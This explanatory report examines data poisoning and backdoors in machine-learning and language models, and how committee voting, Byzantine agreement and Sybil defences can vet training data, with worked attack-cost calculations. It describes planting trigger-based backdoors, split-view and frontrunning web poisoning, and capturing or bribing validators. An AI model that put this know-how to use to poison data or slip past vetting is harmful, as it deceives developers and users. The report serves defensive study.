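# Consensus-based validation of training data against data poisoning: what network agreement can and cannot prevent

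## What data poisoning is and what validators can agree on

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change how the trained model behaves. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so anyone who controls some of them has some influence over what it does. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Later attacks outside the laboratory targeted systems that kept learning from the public after release. In 2016 Twitter users fed offensive comments to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour.

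Large language models learn mostly from text on the public web, so an attacker can also poison one without access to the model, by altering pages that its developer will later collect. When Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this method in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a later attempt, a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code where AI companies' crawlers will pick it up. Landymore left open whether many sites would join and whether the companies could simply filter out the code.

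One proposed defence is to let data into a training set only after several parties agree on it. A validator is a person, organisation or program whose approval counts towards that decision. The protection this gives depends heavily on what the validators agree about and what the attacker wants.

### What attackers want, and how researchers count

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. The simplest method is label flipping, which attaches wrong labels to training examples. It may require mislabeling a large share of the data, according to NIST, and developers can usually detect the damage because the model scores lower on ordinary tests. Poison Fountain uses buggy code for the same general purpose.

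A backdoor is harder to notice. An attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In BadNets, an early demonstration from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a category of their choice. The trained model then put any picture with the patch into that category. In text, a trigger can be a single word fragment, a sentence or a writing style, according to the survey of such attacks in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The model performs normally without the trigger, so a test that does not include it will not reveal the backdoor.

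Other attackers want the model to repeat a particular falsehood to anyone who asks about the subject, with no trigger involved. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, counts the deliberate insertion of misleading information as a form of poisoning. Online groups now attempt it openly. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported on a Reddit community with 46,000 followers, and on a search engine's AI summary that had wrongly announced Donald Trump's death from rabies. The error in the summary does not show that the false claim had entered any model's training data, because a search summary can draw on pages fetched when the user asks the question.

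Researchers measure the effect of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German when a trigger was present, and measured the percentage of triggered outputs that switched. They also measured how often the model stayed in its original language without the trigger, which matters because a backdoor that activates at random would soon be noticed.

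The size of an attack can be measured in two ways. The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The contamination rate is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, which is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a fraction of documents, images or tokens (the word fragments into which a language model's text is cut). A thousand poisoned documents are 0.1% of a million documents and 0.0001% of a billion. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the tokens that their largest model trained on. If an attack's success depends on the rate, a developer can dilute the poison with more clean data. If it depends on the count, dilution does little, and vetting has to bring the number of poisoned documents below a fixed limit however large the collection grows.

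### One document's route into a model

A small website might have a page that explains how to adjust bicycle brakes. At publication, an attacker could write such a page from scratch, or change someone else's if the site lets the public edit. Editors and moderators are the natural validators at this stage, but most of the web has none.

The next step is crawling, the automatic collection of pages. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two ways the results reach people who train models. Some dataset makers publish only an index, a list of addresses with a caption or label for each, and users download the content themselves. LAION-5B, for example, is an index of five billion image addresses. Others publish a snapshot, a complete copy taken at one moment, as Wikipedia does twice a month.

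A page in an index can change between the day the index's maker looked at it and the day a user downloads it. If the owner of the brake site stops paying for the domain name during that time, anyone may buy the name and put something else at the same address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. A snapshot prevents this but allows another attack, which they call frontrunning. An attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach a page can edit it shortly beforehand, so that the edit is copied before any moderator reacts. A validator at this stage could check that the downloaded page matches the indexed one, or could hold a snapshot back until moderators have reviewed recent edits.

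The developer then filters the collection to remove duplicates, junk and anything that looks suspicious. An outside attacker can no longer change the collected page, though an insider could, and the outsider may have written it to get past the filter. A panel of validators could read the page and vote on it at this stage, but the volume of data is an obstacle. NIST judges that finding poisoned data within a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

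During pretraining, the model then learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Afterwards, validators can no longer inspect or remove the brake page as a separate item. It remains only as a slight influence on the model's parameters, and removing that influence exactly requires retraining from scratch or from a saved intermediate version. Developers have defences that work during or after training, but validators have to vote on documents before training begins.

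The last stage is fine-tuning, which turns the raw model into an assistant by training it further on much smaller sets of model answers and human preferences. The brake page may play no part here. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead join the outside contractors who often supply this data, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. Second readers can check a set of this size far more easily than a web crawl. But they cannot undo the earlier stages by approving good examples, because backdoors from pretraining can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, according to NIST.

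People along this route trust one another without much checking. Users trust the index maker to give everyone the same accurate list, the snapshot maker to moderate well, the download tool's author to fetch what is on the list, and every website to keep serving the same content. Consensus schemes try to replace some of that trust with agreement among several parties.

### Four things validators can agree on

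A committee is the group of validators assigned to judge one submission. Its quorum is the number of approvals a submission needs, so a committee of seven with a quorum of five admits the brake page once five members approve it. Collusion is coordinated voting by participants who are supposed to judge independently. A Sybil identity is one of several identities that a single actor presents as separate participants, such as one of the Wikipedia accounts a vandal uses to keep restoring the same edit.

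At a minimum, validators can agree that they hold the same bytes. They check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The index maker publishes the fingerprint of the brake page, and each user computes it again after downloading and discards the page if the two differ. This catches changes made by the buyer of the lapsed domain. It doesn't catch a page that was already poisoned when the index maker took the first fingerprint. If ten parties confirm that fingerprint, they have confirmed only that they all hold the same poisoned page. More parties do help against a corrupt index maker, who cannot quietly give different lists to different users if the fingerprints are in a public log. The check also rejects a lot of harmless material, because a site that resizes a picture changes its hash. When Carlini and colleagues compared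 an image dataset from 2018 with the same addresses in 2023, well over half of the pictures still online no longer matched.

Validators can go further and agree that an example or its label is good. A careful committee should reject a photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit". The voters may also be programs. NIST describes an early method that trained several models on different parts of a dataset and removed examples by majority vote among them. Clean-label poison defeats this kind of agreement because its content and label both look correct to a reviewer. Even careful, honest reviewers can miss it, since people may not perceive the change that affects the model. Label checks still make poisoning harder, because clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with false labels.

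A third approach, corroboration, is to trust content because it appears in several sources believed to be independent. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2023 accepting a picture and caption only if many websites carry them. Corroboration catches the claim that oil on the pads improves braking if it appears only on the brake page, but may well approve it if one person has published it on forty sites. The members of the Reddit group are presumably real and separate people, but their posts are not independent evidence either when they have agreed beforehand what to write.

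Finally, validators can agree that a participant's model update is acceptable. This happens in federated learning, where participants, typically hospitals that may not pool patient records, keep their data and send only changes to the model, called model updates, for others to combine. The validators never see the data, so designers have found other ways to check the updates. In *TITAN-FedAnil+* (2026), a group of reputable companies compares the updates with one another and excludes statistical outliers. *PoCQ* (2026) reviews several other designs. In one, each validator votes according to the accuracy it measures on its own private data. In another, validators retrain each update, which can take minutes per update for a large medical model. A further design has participants prove cryptographically that they did the training. That stops freeloaders, but the proof is just as valid when the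 training data was corrupt. *PoCQ*'s account illustrates a problem that *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI and blockchains, leaves unsolved: how a network can establish that an update is valid without repeating the work.

An accuracy test catches an update that makes the model worse on the validators' own data, but it can miss a backdoor, because the validators do not know the trigger and their test data is unlikely to contain it. Outlier screening can also fail, because an attacker can shape an update to resemble those from honest participants.

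Most tests of committee voting come from federated learning, and they are only indirect evidence about vetting data. Validators there vote on model updates, each of which blends the effect of many examples, so they don't read any documents, and rejecting an update doesn't identify a bad one. Attackers also have different options. A participant in federated learning can tamper with the update directly, without poisoning any data, and can do so again in every round, while someone who writes a web page contributes text and has no say in how the model learns from it. Results on what happens when some voters lie should carry over reasonably well to vetting data, but results on how often honest voters recognise poison carry over much less. In FIU News' *People can poison AI models to unleash real world chaos*, Ervin Moore, who builds such systems at Florida International University, acknowledged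 that checking whether a user's data is honest before it reaches the model remains a challenge for federated learning.

### A permanent record and a correct one

Moore used a blockchain to address that challenge, as do many of the schemes. A blockchain is a ledger with copies held by many parties. Each block of entries includes a hash of the block before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks the link to everything after it. In FIU News' *How poisoned data can trick AI* (2025), Moore and a colleague, M. Hadi Amini, argue that automated consensus can help validate updates and flag anomalies, and that time-stamped entries let an investigator trace a poisoned input to its origin. They also say that poisoning may not be entirely preventable.

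Only the tracing part of that argument is about the ledger. Tracing is useful because a developer who discovers a backdoor a year later can find out who submitted the data and who approved it. NSA recommends an append-only, signed record of changes for a similar reason, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. The check on whether an update or document is sound happens before anything is recorded. In *TITAN-FedAnil+*, the companies do this check by comparing updates, and the chain preserves whatever they accept, including any poisoned updates they miss.

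The same thing can happen with Wikipedia's snapshots, which involve no blockchain. A vandal changes an article minutes before the copying program reaches it, and an editor corrects the live article soon afterwards. The snapshot still contains the vandal's version, and everyone who downloads it can verify that they have received the same false text.

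## How many dishonest validators a vote can tolerate

A committee vote keeps poison out only while the honest members can outvote the dishonest ones. If a scheme picks its committees at random, a few will have a dishonest majority by chance, even when most validators in the pool are honest. An attacker with unlimited submissions can keep trying until enough of them reach those committees. The number of tries needed depends on the share of dishonest validators, the size of the committee and how often honest members miss poison, and can be calculated with fairly simple probability.

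### The chance of a captured committee

Suppose that a fraction q of a large pool of validators works for the attacker, and that the scheme draws a fresh committee of m members at random for each submission. The probability that i particular members are dishonest and the other m − i are honest is q^i × (1 − q)^(m − i). There are C(m, i) = m! / (i! × (m − i)!) ways to pick those i members, so the probability of exactly i dishonest members is the product of the two. In a captured committee, dishonest validators have enough votes to decide the outcome. If the quorum is k approvals, this happens whenever i is k or more:

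capture probability = Σ C(m, i) × q^i × (1 − q)^(m − i), summed over i = k, k + 1, …, m

Under majority voting with an odd m, k is (m + 1)/2, which means four votes out of seven or eleven out of twenty-one.

This is also the probability that a poisoned submission gets in, assuming that the attacker cannot influence who sits on a committee, that honest validators judge independently of one another, and that they reject every poisoned item they see. The last assumption is far too favorable to the defender, but it is a useful starting point.

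In the table, the attacker's goal is 250 accepted items, because Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with that many documents. Dividing 250 by the capture probability gives the average number of submissions the attacker needs. These figures, and the other worked numbers below without a named source, are the author's own calculations.

| Dishonest share (q) | Capture probability, committee of 7 | Submissions for 250 acceptances | Capture probability, committee of 21 | Submissions for 250 acceptances |
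|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 7,500 | 0.097% | 258,000 |
| 30% | 12.6% | 1,980 | 2.6% | 9,470 |
| 40% | 29.0% | 863 | 17.4% | 1,430 |
| 50% | 50% | 500 | 50% | 500 |

With a fifth of the pool dishonest, tripling the committee multiplies the attacker's work by about 34. Each extra pair of members cuts the capture probability by roughly 40%, compared with only about 7% when 40% of the pool is dishonest. At half, committee size makes no difference, because any odd committee is as likely to have a dishonest majority as an honest one, so the attacker needs 500 submissions on average. Above half, larger committees help the attacker. The defence therefore depends on keeping q, the dishonest share, well below 50%, which is hard if one person can register as many validators or pay others for their votes.

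The binomial sum treats each seat as a separate draw, which is nearly right for a large pool. In a small pool, every dishonest validator who takes a seat leaves fewer for the remaining seats. If the pool has N validators and D of them are dishonest, the exact probability is hypergeometric:

capture probability = Σ C(D, i) × C(N − D, m − i) / C(N, m), summed over i = k, k + 1, …, m

For a committee of seven from a pool of 1,000 with 200 dishonest members, this also gives 3.3%. From a pool of 20 with four dishonest members, it gives 0.7%, because all four would have to land on the same committee. With only three dishonest members, capture is impossible. A consortium of twenty known hospitals is therefore somewhat safer than the binomial figure suggests, but one more dishonest hospital raises its risk much more than one more dishonest account raises an open network's.

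Blockchain designers use the same formula to choose committee sizes. *An Efficient and Robust Committee Structure for Sharding Blockchain* (2021) considers a network of 4,000 computers, of which just under a third are malicious. A random committee of 240 has a malicious majority with a probability below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. In federated learning, *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does a similar calculation for 1,000 participants and concludes that an attacker has a noticeable chance of success only by controlling more than half of them. That rule is fair for large committees but would be misleading for a committee of seven, which an attacker controlling 20% of the same thousand participants would capture one time in thirty.

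Li and colleagues' scheme also shows how the assumption of random assignment can fail. Their preferred method gives committee seats to the participants whose model updates scored best in the previous round. They note that malicious participants could behave normally until they hold half the seats, but calculate the risk by assuming that everyone performs about equally well, which makes the draw effectively random. If the attacker's participants have better data or hardware than average, they will hold a larger share of the seats than of the pool, and the formula will understate the risk.

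For some systems a single captured committee is already too many. *Holdout SGD* (2020), a federated-learning design that draws new committees in every training round, gives a committee size that is large enough to avoid any dishonest majority across T draws, except with probability δ:

committee size = 2 × (1 + 2q) / (1 − 2q)² × ln(T/δ)

For a million submissions and a 1% risk of even one capture, this comes to about 144 members if 20% of the pool is dishonest, and about 1,660 if 40% is. The size grows slowly with the number of submissions but very fast as the dishonest share, q, approaches one half. These figures are for near-certainty, and data vetting can usually use fewer members because the attacker needs hundreds of captures.

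### When honest validators make mistakes

Voting can still work when honest validators sometimes miss poison, as long as their mistakes are independent. If each honest validator approves a poisoned item with probability e, a randomly chosen committee member votes for the poison with probability q + (1 − q) × e, which can replace q in the capture formula. If 20% of validators are dishonest and the others miss 10% of poison, the combined figure is 28%. A committee of seven then admits about 10% of poisoned submissions, and one of 21 admits 1.6%. Adding members still helps because the combined figure is below one half.

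This is an application of the 1785 Condorcet jury theorem. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly between two options, and that the votes are independent once the right answer is fixed. The probability that the majority is right then approaches one as the number of voters grows. If each voter is more often wrong than right, it approaches zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large crowd of mediocre reviewers would be almost as reliable as a perfect one, which makes voting on data look attractive.

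Reviewers of a document all read the same document, so their votes are not independent given the truth. Dietrich and List (2004) analysed this problem for criminal trials in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In their example, if you know a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit as well. The votes are at best independent given the evidence, so a larger jury only gets closer to what an ideal reader of that evidence would decide. Dietrich and List proved that, as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

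For data poisoning, the corresponding quantity is the common miss rate s, the share of poisoned submissions that every honest validator would approve because none can see the fault. A committee admits all of these, whoever sits on it. It admits the remaining 1 − s only if the attacker has captured it:

acceptance probability = s + (1 − s) × capture probability

With s = 0.05 and 20% of the pool dishonest, a committee of seven admits 8.2% of poisoned submissions, so the attacker needs to submit about 3,060. A committee of 21 raises that to about 4,910, but no committee size can raise it above 5,000, even if every validator in the pool is honest. If the honest members of the committee of 21 caught everything, the attacker would need 258,000 submissions, so a miss rate of one in twenty removes about 98% of that protection.

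The 5% is only an illustration. Treating s as fixed also favors the defender, since the attacker decides what to submit. An attacker who knows how to make clean-label poison can submit only that, which pushes s towards 1 and the number of submissions needed towards 250.

AI reviewers can also make the same mistakes as each other, even if different companies make them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority label of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated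 panel of equally accurate but independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli summarised this with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent judges. At the measured correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even for methods that had access to the right answers.

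This doesn't measure s for poisoned data. The questions came from a collection known for human disagreement, nobody designed them to deceive, and newer models may make different mistakes. But an attacker would look for inputs on which the validators fail together, so the correlation between their errors on ordinary questions may well underestimate the problem.

### Rate limits and bans

The number of submissions an attack needs offers little protection unless each one requires money, time or effort. If a website accepts anonymous files by the thousand, an attacker can make 7,500 submissions in an afternoon. With a limit of ten a day per account, the same attack would take about two years from one account, but just over a week from a hundred. If the honest members of the committee of 21 catch every poisoned submission, an attacker with a hundred accounts would need 258 days, and someone would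 probably notice.

If accounts are banned after their first rejection, the attacker needs to count accounts rather than submissions. If the acceptance probability is a, an account gets an average of a / (1 − a) poisoned items through before it is banned. With 20% of the pool dishonest and no common misses, an attacker would use up about 7,250 accounts to get 250 items past the committee of seven, and about 258,000 to get them past the committee of 21. With s = 0.05, the second figure falls to about 4,660. That many accounts may still be hard to obtain if each must belong to a verified person, but easy if an email address is enough.

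Bans also hurt honest contributors. If a committee wrongly rejects 2% of good documents, someone who contributes a hundred of them has an 87% chance of being banned under a one-strike rule. A sensible scheme would tolerate a few rejections, but waiting until the third rejection to ban an account also lets the attacker use a third as many accounts. Neither bans nor rate limits do much to stop poison that the attacker expects every validator to approve. At ten items a day, one account could place 250 of these in 25 days without a rejection.

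### A majority or two thirds

Many blockchain systems need more than two thirds of their participants to be honest, while the committees above needed only a majority. The difference comes from how the votes are counted. When each validator sends one vote to a trusted counter who announces the result, dishonest validators can vote wrongly but cannot make others disagree about the result. In a network without a trusted counter, participants have to establish the result among themselves, and a dishonest one can tell different people different things.

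*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this as an army whose generals can communicate only by messenger. (A Byzantine participant is one that may deviate from the rules in any way, including in coordination with others.) Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports being told to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, because loyal lieutenants have to obey a loyal commander. If the commander is the traitor and sent the lieutenants different orders, the first lieutenant sees exactly the same messages, so he attacks in that case too. The second lieutenant, who in that case really was ordered to retreat, retreats by the same reasoning, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

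Lamport and colleagues extended the argument to larger groups and proved that agreement by such unsigned messages requires more than two thirds of the generals to be loyal. Unforgeable signatures remove this limit, because the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders and expose a commander who issued conflicting ones. The limit returns, even with signatures, if messages can be delayed for an unknown time. *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (2019), a post on the distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, explains that this happens because a participant who hears nothing from a colleague cannot tell a crash from a slow connection, so the group has to be able to decide without waiting for everyone.

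If three of ten participants may be dishonest, the others can wait for at most seven votes, because those three might never reply. Up to three of the seven votes may still be false, since the missing votes might belong to honest participants on slow connections. At least four votes are then honest, which is a majority of the seven honest participants, so no conflicting decision can also gather a majority of them. With nine participants, three of them dishonest, the group could wait for only six votes, and as few as three might be honest. That is only half of the six honest participants, and the other three might be deciding the opposite.

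The stricter threshold requires much larger random committees. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates the size needed to keep each committee's risk of failure to about one in a million when 25% of the network is dishonest. A committee needs more than 600 members if it fails once a third of them are dishonest, but only 80 if it can tolerate just under half.

A developer who assembles its own training set can avoid the overhead of Byzantine agreement by collecting and counting the votes itself. This requires trust in the developer, but the developer will train the model anyway and could add any data it liked. Byzantine agreement is worth the overhead mainly when several organisations maintain a dataset together and none of them will let another count the votes.

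A developer might still choose a quorum above a majority to make it less likely that dishonest members alone can admit a poisoned document. If 20% of the pool is dishonest, requiring five approvals instead of four from a committee of seven lowers that chance from 3.3% to 0.47%. But any three members can then block a good document, and about 15% of committees contain at least three dishonest members. A large developer can probably tolerate losing some good web pages, but the loss may be too great for a hospital network with few records of a rare disease. Raising the quorum also doesn't lower the common miss rate, since poison that no honest member can detect gets unanimous approval.

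A Byzantine protocol ensures that honest participants reach the same decision, but that decision can be wrong. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but wrote that this would require "saying precisely what a bad plan is", which they did not attempt. They added that a small number of traitors can swing a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is reasonable for battle plans, but when honest reviewers are evenly split on poisoned data, the poison may just be hard to see, and accepting the data would still be a mistake.

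### Average error and a single trigger

Since no vote will catch everything, it matters how much poisoned data a learning algorithm can tolerate. Kearns and Li gave the classic answer for malicious noise, in which an adversary may, with probability η, replace each training example with anything. They showed that if η is ε/(1 + ε) or higher, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε on new examples for every distribution of the data. For an error rate of 1%, the contamination has to stay below about 0.99% of examples. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of their proof.

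The proof needs only two possible inputs, a common one that appears with probability 1 − ε and a rare one that appears with probability ε. Two candidate rules agree on the common input and disagree on the rare one. Whenever the adversary supplies an example, it supplies the rare input with the wrong label. Correctly labelled copies of the rare input then make up (1 − η) × ε of the data, and wrongly labelled copies make up η. These shares are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so more data will not help. Any learner that gets one case right must get the other wrong, with an error of at least ε.

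The same relation also gives the damage for a known amount of noise. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reports that the lowest error anyone can guarantee is about η/(1 − η) for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input, and proves that an efficient algorithm can achieve half that error if the model may answer at random. Poisoners may also choose which examples to alter, which this noise model doesn't allow. The paper shows that the guaranteed error then rises only to 2η, or 1.5η with random answers. In all these results, the harm is proportional to the contamination rate.

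The theory for simple classifiers bounds the average error over ordinary inputs, which doesn't rule out a backdoor. If 250 poisoned documents get into a collection of a billion, the poisoning rate is one in four million, and the theory puts the unavoidable error at about one in four million too. But ordinary users might type a backdoor's trigger once in a billion queries, or never, so the model could do what the attacker wants every time the trigger appears and still be within the bound.

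Theoretical work on targeted attacks shows that a tiny contamination rate does not guarantee a low error on any particular input. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) describes earlier results in which an attacker targeting one test input raises the error on it from, say, 1% to 50%. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who sees both the training data and the target input before changing a fraction η of the examples. If some rule in the class available to the learner fits the data perfectly, the best achievable error on the target is on the order of d × η, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated those rules can be. If no rule does, the additional error is on the order of √(d × η), and a learner that makes no random choices can be wrong almost every time. When d is in the millions,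 even one poisoned example in four million may not be negligible. These results describe worst cases with a very well-informed attacker, so they don't predict what happens to a particular language model.

In the mathematical model of *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), different quantities determine accuracy on clean data and the success rate of a backdoor attack. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in simple models while barely affecting their performance on clean data. A vetting scheme that keeps contamination below some small percentage therefore guarantees little protection against backdoors.

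### The defender's bill

A defender has to examine every item to stop an attacker who needs to get a few hundred through. If three people each spend one minute on every document in a collection of a billion, the work takes 50 million hours, or a year for 25,000 people working 2,000 hours each. Committees of seven would take about 117 million hours, and committees of 21 350 million hours.

Whether the larger committee is worth the extra reviewing depends mostly on the common miss rate, s. With 20% of validators dishonest and no common misses, moving from seven members to 21 triples the reviewing and makes the attacker's task 34 times as long. With s = 0.05, the same change means the attacker needs only 60% more submissions. It would almost certainly be better to spend some of the extra 233 million hours finding out what the validators miss.

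Checking a random sample is much cheaper but works badly against a fixed number of poisoned documents. Reviewers who read 1% of the collection have a 92% chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. But on average they will remove only two or three, unless the one they find leads them to the others through a shared author, website or account. AI reviewers could read the whole collection for a small fraction of what human reviewers would cost. But if ten of them share their blind spots as much as Kohli's judges did, their votes are worth only between two and three independent votes.

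## Fake identities, collusion and bought votes

An attacker can raise the share of dishonest validators by registering more of them or by paying honest ones to change their votes. Registering more is easy if the network cannot tell whether two accounts belong to the same person.

### Why an open network cannot count its members

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper from Microsoft Research, argues that a large network without a trusted authority cannot ensure that each identity belongs to a different participant, except under conditions Douceur considered unrealistic. In Douceur's model, participants know one another only through messages. The model otherwise favors the defender, since every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and participants can sign their messages with cryptographic keys. A signature shows that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but one person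 can hold any number of keys.

Without an authority, members can test each newcomer themselves. The test must require something one participant could not easily supply twice, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute or storing a large file. Douceur proved that anyone with ρ times the resources of the weakest member can pass as ρ members. If an ordinary laptop can pass, someone who rents the computing power of 600 laptops can present 600 identities.

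The members also have to test all identities at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass the test under one name, then reuse the same machines to pass under another, without limit. Storage tests partly avoid this problem because members can keep asking for pieces of the file, but the file then fills most of each member's disk for as long as they belong to the network.

Members could instead accept anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. If only three members have to vouch, three dishonest members can bring in as many fake ones as they like. Requiring 100 is stricter, but if 800 honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with one laptop can pass the tests of eight groups of 100 under eight different names.

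Douceur conceded that a network could do without an authority if all participants had nearly the same resources, everyone tested all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeded the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. A network may also rely on an authority without its designers noticing. For example, if it allows one account per internet address, it depends on the organisations that hand out addresses. A developer that assembles its own training set can act as the authority, so the result is mainly a problem for networks that let strangers vote without checking who they are.

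### The price of a majority

If a pool has 800 honest and 200 dishonest validators, an attacker can bring the dishonest share to half by adding 600 fake identities. At that point, enlarging the committees no longer helps. The attack costs $6,000 if an account costs $10, but requiring a $1,000 deposit from each validator raises the total to about $600,000.

An attacker does not need to go that far. Buying about 333 extra accounts for $3,330 raises the dishonest share from 20% to 40%. If each committee has 21 members and the honest ones catch every poisoned submission, the attacker then needs about 1,430 submissions to get 250 accepted, down from 258,000.

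Deposits are less of an obstacle than their size suggests, because the attacker expects to get them back. If money earns 5% a year, tying up $600,000 for a month costs $2,500, which is less than the accounts cost at $10 each. The main deterrent is the risk of losing the deposit, so the network has to discover the poison before it returns the money. Since a backdoor can stay hidden for a long time, the network might hold deposits for a year. The attacker would then lose $30,000 in interest, but each honest validator would also lose $50, and some volunteers would probably leave.

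### Ways to limit identities

The most direct remedy is a registry that admits each person or organisation once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities completely, but notes that Douceur offered no method for ensuring that each participant gets exactly one certificate. A registry that checks passports stops people from opening thousands of accounts, though some will get through with stolen documents. It also excludes people who lack identity documents or need to stay anonymous. A registry of hospitals or universities is harder to enter fraudulently, since few attackers can set up such an institution, but it excludes every independent reviewer.

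Computational puzzles make each identity cost money in hardware and electricity, without requiring identity documents. A network can repeat the puzzles so that the cost continues. Anyone with an old computer or expensive electricity is at a disadvantage, while an attacker with access to a data centre can afford many identities.

Many open networks no longer give each participant an equal vote. *Swiper* (Tonkikh and Freitas, 2023) explains that they typically give each participant a weight and assume that the attacker controls no more than a certain fraction of the total. If the weight is the money a participant has deposited, called a stake, splitting it among 600 accounts doesn't increase an attacker's voting power. This removes the Sybil problem, but it gives more voting power to participants who deposit more money. A doctor with no savings would have less say over medical training data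 than a speculator who can't recognise false medical advice.

Proof of personhood tries to verify that each account belongs to a different living human. Some systems scan irises, and others ask everyone to attend short video meetings at the same time. The meetings apply Douceur's simultaneous test, with human attention as the scarce resource. These checks stop one person from running hundreds of accounts alone, but not from paying hundreds of others to register and hand over their accounts. They also exclude people who refuse to give biometric data or cannot attend the meetings.

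Social-graph checks use the connections between accounts to find fakes. The underlying assumption is that an attacker can easily create fake accounts and link them to each other, but can persuade only a few honest people to link to any of them. An algorithm starts from accounts known to be honest and flags clusters that it can reach only through a few links. The maximum number of fakes that get through grows roughly in proportion to the number of links the attacker obtains from honest people, so the method works badly where people accept requests from strangers. Newcomers and people with few contacts may also be flagged.

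### Real people who vote together

Even a perfect registry does not prevent collusion among real, distinct people. In the pool of 800 honest and 200 dishonest validators, an attacker could reach half by adding 600 fake identities or by winning over only 300 honest members, because each convert adds a dishonest vote and removes an honest one. If a fake account costs $10, paying an honest validator to switch is cheaper at any price under $20.

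How well bribery can replace control depends on what the bribed members are able to do. *Competition, Collusion, and Corruption* (2026) simulated attacks on Bullshark and Mysticeti, two protocols that blockchains use to agree on the order of transactions. In Bullshark, one dishonest validator paid three honest ones to ignore a victim's block of transactions, which the rules allowed them to do. The attack's success rate was 66.3%, compared with 58.2% when the attacker controlled all four validators. The rate was higher with bribery partly because the attack also harms the validators who carry it out, and harm to bribed validators does not lower the attacker's score. In Mysticeti, the same bribe made no difference. Bullshark is the closer comparison for a vote on data, because a bribed committee member can do exactly what a dishonest one can.

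Spreading votes among more people does not necessarily make them harder to buy. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) examined bribery in digital currencies and found that when small participants join an attack, most of the harm falls on others. The same would apply to a dataset with a thousand validators. If poison makes the dataset worthless, each validator loses a thousandth of its value, and may accept a fairly small bribe to risk that.

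A network can look for validators who vote alike, much as FoolsGold, a federated-learning defence, gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar. But honest validators also agree on most documents. An attacker's group can vote normally on everything except the few hundred documents it wants to admit, so a statistical test has very little to detect.

### Paying validators to agree

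Large validation jobs require paid validators, but the network usually has no answer key for checking their votes. A common solution is to pay everyone who votes with the majority. SchellingCoin, an early blockchain proposal of this kind, assumed that people who cannot communicate will choose the most obvious answer, which is usually the truth. A validator who expects the others to vote truthfully then expects to earn the reward by doing the same.

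By the same reasoning, if you expect the other voters to approve a poisoned document, you get paid only if you approve it too. Honest voting and approving the poisoned document are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no single voter gains by acting differently. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders have visibly backed the wrong answer.

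Even without an attacker, validators who are paid for matching the majority can settle into an equilibrium where they approve everything unread. If one document in a thousand is bad, a validator who does this will match an honest majority 99.9% of the time. A careful reader who misjudges 2% of documents will match it only about 98% of the time, and earn slightly less for much more work.

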